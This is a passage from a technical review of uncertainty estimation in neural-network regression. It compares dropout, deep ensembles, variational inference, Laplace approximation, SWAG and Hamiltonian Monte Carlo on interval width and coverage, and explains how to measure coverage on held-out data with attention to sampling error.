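The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. With a small $t$, such as 0.1, most values of $\tilde z$ are close to 0 or 1, and $\tilde z$ changes smoothly with $r$.

Training also needs a reason not to choose a rate of zero, which would usually fit the training data best. The variational reading supplies one. Up to constants, the objective is

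$$\text{average negative log-likelihood} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{layers}}\left[\frac{l^2(1-r)}{2}\lVert W\rVert^2 - K\,H(r)\right]$$

where $W$ is a layer's weight matrix, $K$ is the number of units that the mask acts on, and $H(r) = -r\log r-(1-r)\log(1-r)$. The function $H$ is largest at $r = 0.5$, so this term pulls the rate up towards 0.5, more strongly in wide layers. Because of the factor $1/N$, the pull weakens as data accumulate and the likelihood pushes the rate down.

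Gal and colleagues tested learned dropout rates on data from a straight line plus noise of standard deviation 1, using networks with three layers of 1,024 units. With 10 data points, the rates were near 0.5. With 10,000, they fell to between 0.2 and 0.4, and the model variance shrank as well. This answers the objection that dropout ignores the amount of data.

The method was not clearly better than tuning by hand. On nine benchmark datasets, it gave a higher test log-likelihood than hand-tuned dropout on four and a lower one on five, including the power-plant data (−2.75 against −2.67). These results include a final step that refitted the noise level. Without that step, the method was worse on eight of the nine datasets.

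*Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) applies concrete dropout to a network that predicts how a car's bumper beam deforms. All 25 learned dropout rates started at 0.10 and ended between 0.078 and 0.143. In all five held-out simulations, a band of two standard deviations either side contained the true position of one point on the beam at every time step. That is overcoverage, since the band should hold about 95%, but five simulations are few, and successive time steps in one crash are far from independent. The simulation with the least accurate prediction had the widest band. However, the simulation with the narrowest band had an error of 4.86%, worse than the average of 4.50%, so a narrow band did not indicate an accurate prediction.

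*Rate-In* (2024) adjusts the dropout rates at prediction time to reach a set loss of information inside the network. On synthetic data, its intervals were narrower and more stable than those from a constant rate of 0.10, and the final rate did not depend on the starting one. The user still has to choose how much information to lose, instead of choosing the rate.

### A gap in the training data

Learning the rate changes how wide the dropout band is overall. An experiment from December 2025 looked at where the band is wide. Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, generated outcomes from a known curve, a sine wave plus a quadratic, over inputs from −1.3 to 1.3. They left out all training data between −0.5 and 0.5, then fitted three models to 15, 50 and 150 points:

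- a dropout network with two hidden layers of 32 units and a rate of 0.15;
- a Gaussian process;
- a Bayesian neural network, with weights drawn from the posterior by a sampling algorithm.

All three models fitted the curve better with more data points. The Gaussian process and the Bayesian network had 95% bands that were narrow near the data and wide in the gap and beyond the ends. The dropout band had roughly the same width everywhere. When Djupskås and colleagues raised the standard deviation of the noise from 0.05 to 0.2, the dropout band widened overall, but it was still no wider in the gap. Four repeats with different random seeds gave different predictions, but the width of the band was again roughly constant.

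They found the same pattern with two inputs. They trained a Gaussian process on 500 points and a larger dropout network on 10,000, with a circular hole in the data that hid some rapid oscillations. The Gaussian process was more uncertain inside the hole, but the dropout spread stayed constant there even though the network's errors were large.

The one-layer model helps to explain the flat band. Suppose dropout acts on the last hidden layer, and let $h_k(x)$ be the output of unit $k$ at input $x$. Then

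$$\mathrm{Var}\big(f(x)\big) = r(1-r)\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k^2\,h_k(x)^2$$

The spread does not depend directly on the distance from $x$ to the nearest training record. It changes with $x$ only because the units' outputs change, and inside a gap in the data these tend to be about as large as on either side. Far outside the data, the result depends on the type of unit. The outputs of rectified linear units (ReLU), which are zero up to a threshold and then rise in a straight line, keep growing, while those of tanh units level off. When Gal and Ghahramani extrapolated carbon dioxide records from Mauna Loa, the spread of their ReLU network kept growing and that of their tanh network stayed bounded. They took the widening as a sign of uncertainty, but it may be due more to the shape of the units than to missing data.

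The formula also limits what tuning can achieve, because a higher dropout rate widens the band almost everywhere. Concrete dropout learns one rate per layer, not per input, so it is likely to have the same limit, although retraining also changes the weights. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) attributes the weakness to the dropout masks, which do not explore the possible weights well enough to represent the posterior.

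Djupskås and colleagues did not measure coverage. A band of constant width can still cover 95% of outcomes on average, and a band that widens in the gap may widen too little. They tested one dropout rate on small networks, and they write that more experiments are needed before rejecting the method. Dropout did undercover in *Adaptive Individual Uncertainty under Out-Of-Distribution Shift with Expert-Routed Conformal Prediction* (2025), which compared methods on inputs unlike the training data. Its intervals were among the narrowest and its coverage was among the worst.

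One remedy is to combine dropout networks trained from different random seeds. With 50 training points, Djupskås and colleagues found that the combined band widened in the gap, because the networks disagreed most where they had no data. Training the networks without dropout made the band look even more like those of the Bayesian models. The improvement therefore came from the random starts, and a user who trains several networks has in effect built a deep ensemble.

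### How a deep ensemble gets its disagreement

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained five networks, each with its own random starting weights and shuffled order of the training records. Each network trained on the full training set and learned a mean and a variance by minimising the Gaussian negative log-likelihood. They also tried training each network on a random resample of the records, as older ensemble methods do, but the results got worse. A resample contains only about 63% of the distinct records, so each network learns from less data. An optional step, training on inputs slightly altered to raise the loss, made no significant difference on the regression benchmarks.

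Their ensembles had a better test likelihood than dropout on several benchmarks, including energy use in buildings and naval propulsion, and matched it on the power-plant data. The comparison favours ensembles somewhat, because each network in the ensemble predicted its own noise variance for every input, while the dropout results used one constant. On the energy data, the negative log-likelihood (lower is better) was 1.99 for dropout, 1.61 for a single network with a variance output and 1.38 for the ensemble of five, so more than half of the ensemble's gain over dropout came without ensembling.

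Disagreement between ensemble members measures only the variation that comes from the randomness of training. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) separates this from the variation that would come from drawing different training records, which an ensemble leaves out because all its members learn from the same records. In experiments on several deep-learning tasks, the randomness of training caused more of the variation, which helps explain why ensembles do well in practice.

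### Errors that every member shares

Suppose that each member's predicted mean at some input differs from the true average by three amounts:

- a bias $b$, which comes from the design of the network or from missing inputs;
- a deviation with variance $V_s$, which comes from the particular training records and is the same for every member;
- a deviation with variance $V_u$, which comes from the member's own random start.

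If the deviations are independent, then for $M$ members

$$\text{expected disagreement} = V_u\,\frac{M-1}{M} \qquad\quad \text{expected squared error of the ensemble mean} = b^2 + V_s + \frac{V_u}{M}$$

Calvo-Pardo and colleagues give an equivalent formula for the error. Take $b = 2$ MW, $V_s = 1$ and $V_u = 4$:

| Members | Expected disagreement (MW²) | Expected squared error of the ensemble mean (MW²) |
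|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.2 | 5.8 |
| 50 | 3.9 | 5.1 |
| Unlimited | 4.0 | 5.0 |

Averaging removes the part of the error that the disagreement measures. The remaining error comes from the bias and the shared data, neither of which affects the disagreement. If the bias were 5 MW, the error in the last row would be 26 and the disagreement would still be 4. Disagreement is a useful guide when networks with different random starts disagree on the same inputs where their shared error is large. This is plausible in a gap in the data, but the method doesn't ensure it.

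Networks can share errors for several ordinary reasons. If the plant's output meter read 3 MW too high when the training data were recorded, every network will learn to predict 3 MW too much, and test data from the same meter will not reveal the error. If nobody recorded the condition of the air filters, no network can account for it. Networks with the same structure and weight decay will also smooth over the same sharp bend in the true function.

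Defenders of ensembles often recommend adding members. *Conformal Prediction for Neural Operators* tested this with nominal 90% intervals, and the last column below shows the coverage it found. The middle column shows the coverage calculated by assuming that the true value behaves like one more member's prediction, that predictions are normally distributed, and that the interval extends 1.645 standard deviations either side of the mean.

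| Members | Calculated coverage if the truth resembles a further member | Measured coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 48% | 52% |
| 3 | 64% | 62% |
| 5 | 75% | 68% |
| 7 | 80% | 72% |

Much of the improvement from two members to seven would occur in any small sample, because the standard deviation becomes more reliable as the sample grows. The measured figures then fall behind the calculated ones, so something besides ensemble size lowers the coverage. Dividing by $M-1$ in the standard deviation raises the calculated figures to 59%, 71%, 79% and 83%, each above the corresponding measured figure. Missing noise is an unlikely explanation, since simulations usually have little or none. Errors shared by the members are a likelier one, and they would remain even with a hundred members.

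### When the noise variance absorbs the bias

Another standard remedy is to add noise variance, which can compensate for a shared bias but can also hide it, because the variance output learns from squared errors that include any bias in the mean. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, showed this with a deep ensemble trained on synthetic data that had almost no noise. The ensemble estimated a substantial noise variance, while its members disagreed little in places where its predictions were biased. They report similar inflation of the noise estimate for other methods, and they note that dropout's built-in regularisation itself causes bias.

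This mistake can improve a prediction interval's coverage. In the earlier example, the networks all predict 5 MW too low on humid days, and the noise has a standard deviation of 4 MW. If the members agree and the noise estimate is correct, the interval is ± 7.8 MW around the wrong centre and covers 76% of outcomes. If the variance output absorbs the bias, it learns a variance of $16 + 25 = 41$ MW². The interval grows to ± 12.5 MW and covers 97%, although it is 60% wider than an unbiased network would need and almost all the outcomes it misses lie above it. An engineer who checked only coverage would not notice the bias, and one who took the learned variance to be irreducible noise would wrongly conclude that better modelling of humid days could not help.

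The variance output can fail to absorb the bias in two ways. If a network overfits, its training errors are small and contain little bias for the variance output to learn. If humid days were rare in training but common later, the variance output may never have learned how large the error is on them.

*Can we trust our models?* (2026), a paper on classification, replies in part to Jiménez and colleagues. It accepts their point about bias and proves a related one, that a model's spread, if calibrated, cannot carry information about bias. It disputes their conclusion that epistemic uncertainty estimates are therefore untrustworthy in general, and argues that the spread can be trusted locally, wherever it is calibrated. At the power plant, an engineer could rely on the networks' disagreement for kinds of hours where it matches the error in held-out records. Humid days would fail that check, because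 the networks agree on those days but all predict 5 MW too low.

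## How wide Bayesian neural networks make the interval

A dropout network's spread depends on its dropout rate, and an ensemble's depends on its members' random initializations. In a Bayesian neural network, the prior, the noise model and the data would determine the width of every interval if users could compute the posterior exactly. They can't, so they approximate it, and different approximations give very different widths.

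### The exact calculation

The prior $p(\theta)$ is often an independent normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 for every weight. The likelihood $p(D\mid\theta)$ is the probability of the training outcomes given the weights, and in regression it usually assumes normal noise around the network's output. The posterior and the predictive distribution of a new outcome $y^*$ at input $x^*$ are then:

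$$p(\theta\mid D)=\frac{p(D\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)}{\int p(D\mid\theta')\,p(\theta')\,d\theta'} \qquad\quad p(y^*\mid x^*,D)=\int p(y^*\mid x^*,\theta)\,p(\theta\mid D)\,d\theta$$

The predictive distribution includes the noise, because $p(y^*\mid x^*,\theta)$ does.

Both integrals run over all the weights at once. Gibson, Tipton and colleagues (2026), in *Ribbon*, predicted California house prices with a network of 641 weights. Trying ten values for each weight would take $10^{641}$ evaluations. Linear regression with a normal prior has an exact formula, but a neural network has no such formula because its weights multiply one another and pass through non-linear units. The posterior also has many separate peaks, or modes. Swapping two hidden units along with their weights leaves the function unchanged, so a layer of ten units produces 3,628,800 equivalent copies of each mode. Other modes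 correspond to different functions. *Accelerating Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2025) lists the number of weights, the non-convex shape and the non-linear dependencies as the reasons for approximating.

Haußmann and colleagues divide the approximations by the kind of error they make. Sampling methods are slow, but they would be exact with unlimited computing time. Methods that fit a simple distribution to the posterior are much faster, but more computing time does not remove the error caused by the distribution's simple shape.

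### Mean-field variational inference

The Bayesian argument for dropout rests on variational inference, the search for the member $q$ of a simple family that lies closest to the posterior. In the mean-field version, every weight has its own normal distribution, independent of the others. The best-known algorithm, Bayes by Backprop, works as follows:

1. Give every weight a mean and a standard deviation. This doubles the number of values to learn, as *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) points out.
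2. Draw a set of weights from these distributions.
3. Compute the loss below and adjust the means and standard deviations to reduce it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the loss stops falling.
5. To predict, draw many sets of weights, run the network with each, and build a total-variance interval from the results.

The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(q)=\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[-\log p(D\mid\theta)\big]+\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(\theta)\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log q-\log p\big]$$

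The first term rewards fitting the data, and the second penalises moving away from the prior. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The loss differs from $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p(\theta\mid D))$ only by a constant, so minimising it finds the member of the family closest to the posterior.

This divergence becomes very large if $q$ gives probability to weights that have almost none under the posterior, but it penalises $q$ much less for leaving out weights that are plausible under the posterior. The best $q$ therefore tends to fit inside the posterior and be too narrow.

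### The error with two correlated weights

Suppose the exact posterior of two weights is normal, each with variance 1, and their correlation is $\rho$. The mean-field approximation has variances $s_1^2$ and $s_2^2$ and no correlation. If the means agree, the divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}=\frac12\left[\frac{s_1^2+s_2^2}{1-\rho^2}-\log s_1^2-\log s_2^2+\log(1-\rho^2)-2\right]$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $s_1^2$ to zero gives

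$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}-\frac{1}{s_1^2}=0 \qquad\text{so}\qquad s_1^2=1-\rho^2$$

With a correlation of 0.5, the variance is 0.75 instead of 1. A nominal 95% interval for the weight is then ±1.70 instead of ±1.96 and contains 91% of the posterior probability. With a correlation of 0.9, the variance is 0.19, and the interval of ±0.85 contains 61%.

$1-\rho^2$ is the variance one weight would still have if we knew the other exactly. *Variational bagging* (Fan, Ohn and colleagues, 2025) gives the general large-sample result that each weight's mean-field variance is one divided by its diagonal entry in the precision matrix, the inverse of the covariance matrix.

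A prediction depends on several weights together, and its variance can come out too large as well as too small. Take the straight line $f(x)=a+bx$, fitted with a flat prior to inputs that average 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.44. A steeper line needs a lower intercept to pass through the same points, so the posterior correlation of $a$ and $b$ is −0.9. In units where $a$ and $b$ each have variance 1:

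| Input | Exact variance of $f(x)$ | Mean-field variance | Exact posterior inside the mean-field 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x=1$, near the data | 0.20 | 0.38 | 99% |
| $x=-1$, far from the data | 3.80 | 0.38 | 46% |

The mean-field band has the same width at both inputs. Its variance is $0.19(1+x^2)$, which is smallest at $x = 0$ regardless of where the data lie. The approximation discards the correlation, which in this example contained the information about which inputs the data covered.

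### Why added noise hides the error

The figures above are for $f(x)$, the average outcome. A prediction interval also includes the noise variance, which the mean-field approximation does not necessarily distort. If $V$ is the exact model variance, $V_q$ is the mean-field variance and $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance, the interval is $\sqrt{(V_q+\sigma^2)/(V+\sigma^2)}$ times the correct width. This ratio approaches 1 as $\sigma^2$ grows. The table uses this formula for an output that depends on one of two correlated weights, with $V=1$.

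| Noise variance | Coverage with correlation 0.5 | Coverage with correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 61% |
| 1 | 93% | 87% |
| 4 | 94% | 93% |
| 16 | 95% | 94% |

Good coverage on noisy data is therefore weak evidence that a Bayesian network has the right model variance. Errors in that variance matter most when there is little noise, such as when a network imitates a simulation, and at inputs far from the training data, where the exact model variance is large.

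Mean-field networks can also learn too little from the data. Sheinkman and Wade (2025), in *The Architecture and Evaluation of Bayesian Neural Networks*, fitted noisy samples of $\sin(10x)x^2$ with one hidden layer of 20 to 2,000 units. With 1,000 or more sigmoid units, which level off at both ends, the mean-field network ignored the data and returned the prior's predictions. ReLU networks of the same width did not have this problem. They estimated that keeping all the correlations between weights in a wide network would have taken at least a hundred times as long as sampling from the posterior.

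### A Bayesian last layer

A cheaper option is to be Bayesian about the last layer only. The user trains the network normally, freezes every earlier layer, and treats the outputs $h(x)$ of the last hidden layer as the inputs of a linear regression. With normal noise and independent normal priors of variance $v$ on the last weights, the model variance has an exact formula:

$$\text{model variance at }x=h(x)^\top\left(\frac{Z^\top Z}{\sigma^2}+\frac{I}{v}\right)^{-1}h(x)$$

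Each row of $Z$ holds $h$ for one training record, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The calculation needs no sampling. But it solves a different modelling problem from putting uncertainty on the whole network, as Rodemann, Marquard and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Supervised Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification*.

Freezing the earlier layers removes the uncertainty they share with the last layer, just as knowing one of the two correlated weights cut the variance of the other to 0.75. If the network's output were linear in its weights, a last-layer interval could never be wider than one computed over all the weights with the same prior and noise. The formula also gives nearly the same interval to inputs for which the frozen layers produce nearly the same $h(x)$. An hour at 42 °C could therefore get nearly the same interval as one at 37 °C, the hottest on record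 at the power plant.

### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation also starts from one trained network, but it can cover all the weights:

1. Train the network with a penalty that corresponds to the prior, which finds a peak of the posterior, $\hat\theta$.
2. Compute the curvature of the negative log posterior there. This is a matrix $H$ of second derivatives, called the Hessian.
3. Approximate the posterior by a normal distribution with mean $\hat\theta$ and covariance $H^{-1}$.
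4. Draw weights from it and run the network with each draw, or use the linear approximation $J^\top H^{-1}J$ for the model variance, where $J$ holds the derivatives of the output with respect to the weights.

The Hessian has about 411,000 entries for 641 weights and a trillion for a million weights, so software keeps only part of it. Keeping only the diagonal of $H$ produces the same error as mean-field inference, because each weight's variance becomes the inverse of its diagonal entry.

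The full version can make intervals too wide. In directions where the posterior is nearly flat at its peak, the inverse of the curvature is very large, and the normal distribution extends to weights that fit the data badly. Only the prior then limits the variance. The table shows this for two directions in weight space, the first of which the data determine well and the second hardly at all.

| Curvature from the data | Posterior variance, prior variance 1 | Posterior variance, prior variance 100 |
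|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0099 | 0.0100 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 50 |

Changing the prior barely affects the variance in the first direction but multiplies it by 50 in the second. A network usually has many poorly determined directions, so the prior can strongly influence the width of a Laplace interval.

Laplace intervals undercovered in one test and overcovered in another. Gibson and colleagues fitted a network of ten hidden units to a sine curve with noise that varied with the input, and built nominal 90% bands for the curve itself. The Laplace bands contained the curve at 75% of the inputs, both inside the training range and beyond it. On the California house prices, where the group added a noise estimate to every method's spread, Laplace intervals overcovered and had the worst score for the whole predictive distribution. Gibson and colleagues attribute this to how they set the curvature, the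 prior and the noise scale. Rodemann and colleagues, also with noise that varied with the input, found Laplace intervals wide and conservative. A user should therefore tune the prior variance on held-out data before trusting the width. Even with a good prior, the curvature can misstate the uncertainty if the likelihood is wrong.

### SWAG

Stochastic Weight Averaging-Gaussian (SWAG) uses the movement of the weights late in training instead of the curvature. After training the network, the user continues running stochastic gradient descent and saves the weights at intervals. SWAG fits a normal distribution to these snapshots and predicts with weights drawn from it. *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation* (2026) includes SWAG among six standard methods. *Edge-preserving Bayesian neural networks via hierarchical sparsity-promoting priors* (2026) explains that SWAG, like Laplace,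 describes the area around one mode.

A model with one weight shows what sets the width. Let the average loss have curvature $\lambda$, let the batch gradients have noise variance $c$, and let $\eta$ be the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. After many updates the variance of the weight settles at

$$V=\frac{\eta\,c}{\lambda(2-\eta\lambda)}$$

With $\lambda=1$, $c=0.01$ and $\eta=0.1$, SWAG's variance is 0.0005. If the loss is the negative log-likelihood and the prior is flat, the correct posterior variance is $1/(N\lambda)$, which is 0.001 for 1,000 records and 0.00001 for 100,000. SWAG's variance would be about half the correct value for the smaller dataset and about 50 times it for the larger. The learning rate and batch size determine the spread, much as the dropout rate does for dropout, so a user has to tune them.

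*Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) reports that SWAG's intervals covered far more of the outcomes on the Beijing regression dataset than those of the paper's own low-rank method. But SWAG's intervals had an average width of 87.0, which the paper calls very wide.

### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) does not assume a shape for the posterior. It draws weights from the posterior by simulating motion:

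1. Start from a set of weights and give each weight a random momentum.
2. Take a number of small steps. At each step, the gradient of the log posterior changes the momentum, and the momentum moves the weights.
3. Compute the ratio $r$ of the posterior density times the momentum density at the end of the path to the same product at the start. Accept the new weights with probability $\min(1,r)$, and otherwise keep the old ones.
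4. Draw new momenta and repeat thousands of times, discarding the early draws.

The integral that can't be computed has the same value at both ends of the path, so it cancels in the acceptance ratio $r$. With enough draws, the sample follows the exact posterior, so researchers use HMC as the reference for methods that need less computation.

Each step of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) needs a gradient over the whole training set. The most common version, the No-U-Turn Sampler, chooses the length of each path automatically. Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues (2025), in *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles*, report that it used around 1.1 million gradient calculations per chain on small networks. In Gibson and colleagues' sine experiment, HMC took 19 seconds and the Laplace approximation took 0.01 seconds. The HMC bands covered 82% of the curve inside the training range and 96% of the curve beyond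 it, where dropout bands covered none of the curve.

Getting enough draws is hard because a Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) chain can stay near one mode. It then leaves out the disagreement between modes, and the interval is too narrow. Sheinkman and Wade found HMC more accurate than mean-field inference with one hidden layer, but its intervals for the function were narrower and covered it less often. When they trained on the middle of the input range and tested on the ends, HMC coverage was close to zero. They suggest that the chains failed to explore the posterior. Combining ten mean-field networks trained from different starts improved both accuracy and coverage, which points to the same cause. An HMC result can serve as the reference only if several chains from different starting points agree.

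Stochastic-gradient versions of Markov chain Monte Carlo reduce computation by estimating each gradient from a batch of records. The simplest, Langevin dynamics, adds random noise to ordinary training updates. The estimated gradients and the lack of an acceptance step introduce errors that can make the interval too narrow or too wide.

### Sampling against variational inference at Sandia

Ries, Adams and colleagues, in *Evaluating the quality of uncertainty quantification enabled deep learning models*, compared the two approaches directly in 2022 at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre. They generated 100 datasets from

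$$y=0.5x-8x^2-x^3+2x^4+\varepsilon$$

with noise of variance 1. They kept a block of inputs in the middle out of training and used it as the test set, so the test measured coverage inside a gap. The networks had one hidden layer of 2, 5, 10, 20 or 40 units. Ries and colleagues fitted them by HMC, by variational inference, as an ensemble of 100 random starts, and as 100 networks trained on bootstrapped datasets, which are random resamples of the records. A Gaussian process and a regression that knew the true formula completed the comparison. All the intervals had a nominal coverage of 90%.

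The regression with the true formula covered 90%. HMC networks overcovered on the training inputs, and those with ten or more units also overcovered in the gap. Their intervals in the gap became very wide, averaging 27.4 for 40 units, about eight times the 3.3 needed for the noise alone. The Gaussian process also overcovered on the training inputs, and its intervals widened sharply in the gap.

Ensembles and bootstrapped networks covered far less than 90% everywhere. Their intervals were narrower than those of the regression that was given the formula, which suggests that they left out the noise variance. This part of the comparison is therefore weak evidence about ensembles whose intervals use the total variance.

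The variational networks' intervals were nearly the same width in the gap as where there was data, as in the straight-line example above. The networks' predictions were so inaccurate that the researchers left them out of the error plots, and the 40-unit version did not converge.

A second experiment built intervals for the probability that a point belongs to one of two classes, so no noise variance could mask errors in the spread. Coverage was 90% for HMC with more than two units per layer and about 75% for the Gaussian process, and variational inference fell well short. The variational intervals also became much wider as the networks grew, so they were in the wrong place as well as the wrong width.

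Ries and colleagues conclude that HMC beat variational inference and bootstrapping beat random-start ensembles, though no method was best in every case. They advise non-experts to be cautious with variational networks and acknowledge that other software might have done better. The experiments show that variational inference can fail badly on a small problem, but they do not show whether the approximation itself or the difficulty of training it caused the failure.

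### An earlier comparison at Harvard

Three years before the Sandia study, a group based mainly at Harvard had tested ten approximations against HMC. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Quality of Uncertainty Quantification for Bayesian Neural Network Inference*, gave every method the same prior, the true noise variance of 0.04 and a network of 50 hidden units. Most of the 82 training inputs lay between −6 and −2 or between 2 and 6, with only two in the middle, while the 200 test inputs covered the whole range. These are some of the results for nominal 95% intervals:

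| Method | Root mean squared error | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 0.85 | 86% | 1.79 |
| Stochastic-gradient HMC | 1.18 | 86% | 2.62 |
| Ensemble | 0.90 | 84% | 1.50 |
| Stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics | 0.86 | 75% | 1.37 |
| Variational, with correlated weights | 1.70 | 64% | 1.47 |
| Dropout | 1.45 | 60% | 1.64 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 2.33 | 46% | 1.67 |
| Probabilistic backpropagation | 2.92 | 32% | 0.81 |

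Covering the noise alone takes a width of 0.78, so probabilistic backpropagation, another fast approximation, added almost nothing for uncertainty about the function. Bayes by Backprop's intervals were on average only 7% narrower than those of HMC, but covered 46% instead of 86%. Its error was nearly three times that of HMC, so most of the shortfall in coverage came from wrong predictions and from intervals that were wide in the wrong places. Allowing correlations between weights raised coverage only to 64%.

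Yao and colleagues mainly warned against judging an approximation by its coverage or likelihood. On a second dataset with a gap, the prior allowed much more variable functions than the data required, so the HMC intervals widened a lot in the gap. Probabilistic backpropagation gave narrow intervals and had a better test log-likelihood than HMC, −0.25 against −0.42, because the true curve happened to be smooth there. Coverage still matters more than fidelity to the posterior for someone who needs prediction intervals, but a method that covers well because two errors cancel may not cover well on the next dataset.

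### Priors and cold posteriors

The prior largely determines the interval's width inside a gap in the data, where the data have the least influence. Its effect also depends on the size of the network. If $K$ hidden units each have an output weight with prior variance $v$, the prior variance of the function is proportional to $Kv$, so going from 10 to 40 units with $v$ unchanged doubles the width of the prior band. This may explain some of the growth in the HMC intervals at Sandia. Sheinkman and Wade counteract the effect by shrinking the prior variance of the weights as the layers grow wider. However, Sommer and colleagues warn that too small a variance can make larger classifiers perform worse.

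Some users also change the posterior itself. A tempered posterior raises it to a power set by a temperature $T$:

$$p_T(\theta\mid D)\propto\big[p(D\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)\big]^{1/T}$$

With $T$ below 1, the posterior is "cold" and concentrates more tightly around its peaks. Wenzel and colleagues (2020), cited by Ries and colleagues, found that classifiers could predict better with a cold posterior than with the ordinary one. For a normal posterior, tempering multiplies the variance by $T$. At $T=0.1$, a 95% spread-only interval shrinks to 32% of its width and holds 46% of the original posterior. Noise reduces the effect here too. With a model variance of 4 and a noise variance of 16, the same tempering makes the total-variance interval only 9% narrower.

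Some software tempers only the likelihood. With normal noise, this is the same as fitting the network with noise variance $T\sigma^2$. The prior keeps its full width, so the intervals in a data gap shrink much less than when the whole posterior is tempered. In the poorly determined direction of the Laplace table, with prior variance 1, a temperature of 0.1 reduces the variance from 0.99 to 0.91 if only the likelihood is tempered, and to 0.10 if the whole posterior is. Intervals from a cold posterior therefore depend on which version the software used, and on whether the prediction step adds back the full $\sigma^2$ or only $T\sigma^2$. Ribbon, by Gibson and colleagues, has a similar setting that divides the variance by approximately a chosen constant, which they pick on validation data.

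### Sampling-based networks since 2025

Recent work has made sampling much faster by starting it from trained networks. Sommer and colleagues train a deep ensemble, usually of 12 networks, and run one sampling chain from each. The ensemble supplies several modes, and each chain explores the weights around one of them. The sampler skips the acceptance step and uses a fixed 120,000 gradient calculations per chain. On a protein dataset with 45,730 records, training the ensemble took 12.4 minutes and sampling took another 19.5 minutes, compared with 153 minutes for the No-U-Turn Sampler.

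On six regression datasets, the sampled networks had a higher test log-likelihood than the ensembles they started from (−0.75 against −1.02 on the protein data, for example). Some of the gain came from better predictions, as on the building-energy data, where the error fell from 0.120 to 0.034. Coverage at several nominal levels was about as good as with the No-U-Turn Sampler. A standard convergence check still gave values well above the usual limits, so the draws are not an exact sample from the posterior.

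*On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2026) also reports better predictions and uncertainty estimates from posterior sampling than from the Laplace approximation, mean-field inference or ensembles of ten networks. Its regression networks had about 700 weights, so the result gives little evidence about much larger networks.

*Bayesian Neural Factor Copula Model for Spatial Data* (late 2026) uses stochastic-gradient sampling for a network inside a model of how values at different places depend on each other. Its nominal 95% intervals at places without observations had close to 95% coverage in every simulated scenario. Simpler dependence models gave wider intervals that still undercovered, so the good coverage may be due as much to the flexible dependence model as to the sampling.

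*Modular Bayesian Foundation Models* (2026) compared nominal 90% intervals on seven forecasting datasets, with three random seeds each. Coverage missed 90% by an average of 6.1 percentage points for deep ensembles, 4.9 for dropout and 3.3 for a version of Bayes by Backprop that keeps the correlations between weights. A structured Bayesian network that stores far fewer parameters averaged 3.2, too close to 3.3 to rank the two. For nominal 70% intervals, dropout came closest to the target coverage, so the ranking at 90% does not hold at every level.

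## Measuring coverage on held-out data

The choice of test records alone can make two methods' measured coverage differ by several percentage points. A coverage figure therefore needs an estimate of its sampling error, and it should be measured on records that were not used for training or tuning.

### The procedure

1. Fix the nominal level and the interval formula before looking at any results.
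2. Set aside a test set. Do not use it to train the network, choose the dropout rate or prior, or estimate the noise variance. Those steps need validation records of their own.
3. Compute an interval for every test record and count the share of outcomes inside.
4. Divide the average width by the standard deviation of the outcome in the training records.
5. Repeat with new random splits and new training seeds, and report the spread as well as the average.

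Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2021), in *How to Evaluate Uncertainty Estimates in Machine Learning for Regression?*, describe the held-out testing procedure that most published comparisons follow. It uses ten public datasets and 20 random splits, with 90% of the records for training and 10% for testing. The smallest dataset, on the drag of sailing yachts, has 308 records, so each of its test sets has only about 31.

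Step 2 matters because tuning can bring coverage on the tuning data close to almost any target, as Sluijterman and colleagues found when they adjusted the dropout rate and noise variance. If the test records resemble the tuning records, test coverage will look good too, even if the intervals are wrong for individual inputs.

### The sampling error of a coverage figure

Each test record is either a hit or a miss. If the true coverage is $p$ and the $n$ records are independent, the standard error of the measured coverage is

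$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

| Test records | SE at 50% | SE at 95% | SE at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.1 points | 3.1 points | 1.4 points |
| 200 | 3.5 points | 1.5 points | 0.7 points |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 0.7 points | 0.3 points |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 0.2 points | 0.1 points |

The usual range of two standard errors either side of the measured coverage works badly near 100%. If all 50 test outcomes fall inside their intervals, the estimated standard error is zero, which would imply that the true coverage is known exactly. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) recommends the Clopper-Pearson interval, which is calculated from exact binomial probabilities. For 50 hits out of 50, it runs from 93% to 100%.

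Pernot (2022), in *Prediction uncertainty validation for computational chemists*, calculated how many records a test needs to detect miscoverage 80% of the time. Distinguishing 90% coverage from a 95% target takes about 200 records. Detecting a gap of one percentage point takes more than 2,000, or closer to 4,000 by the normal approximation.

Comparing two methods on separate test sets of 1,000 records, each with coverage near 95%, gives a standard error of 0.97 points for the difference. The gap must exceed about 1.9 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. On a shared test set, only the records where the methods disagree matter. If $b$ outcomes fall inside only the first method's interval and $c$ inside only the second's, then

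$$\text{difference} = \frac{b-c}{n} \qquad\quad \mathrm{SE} \approx \frac{\sqrt{b+c-(b-c)^2/n}}{n}$$

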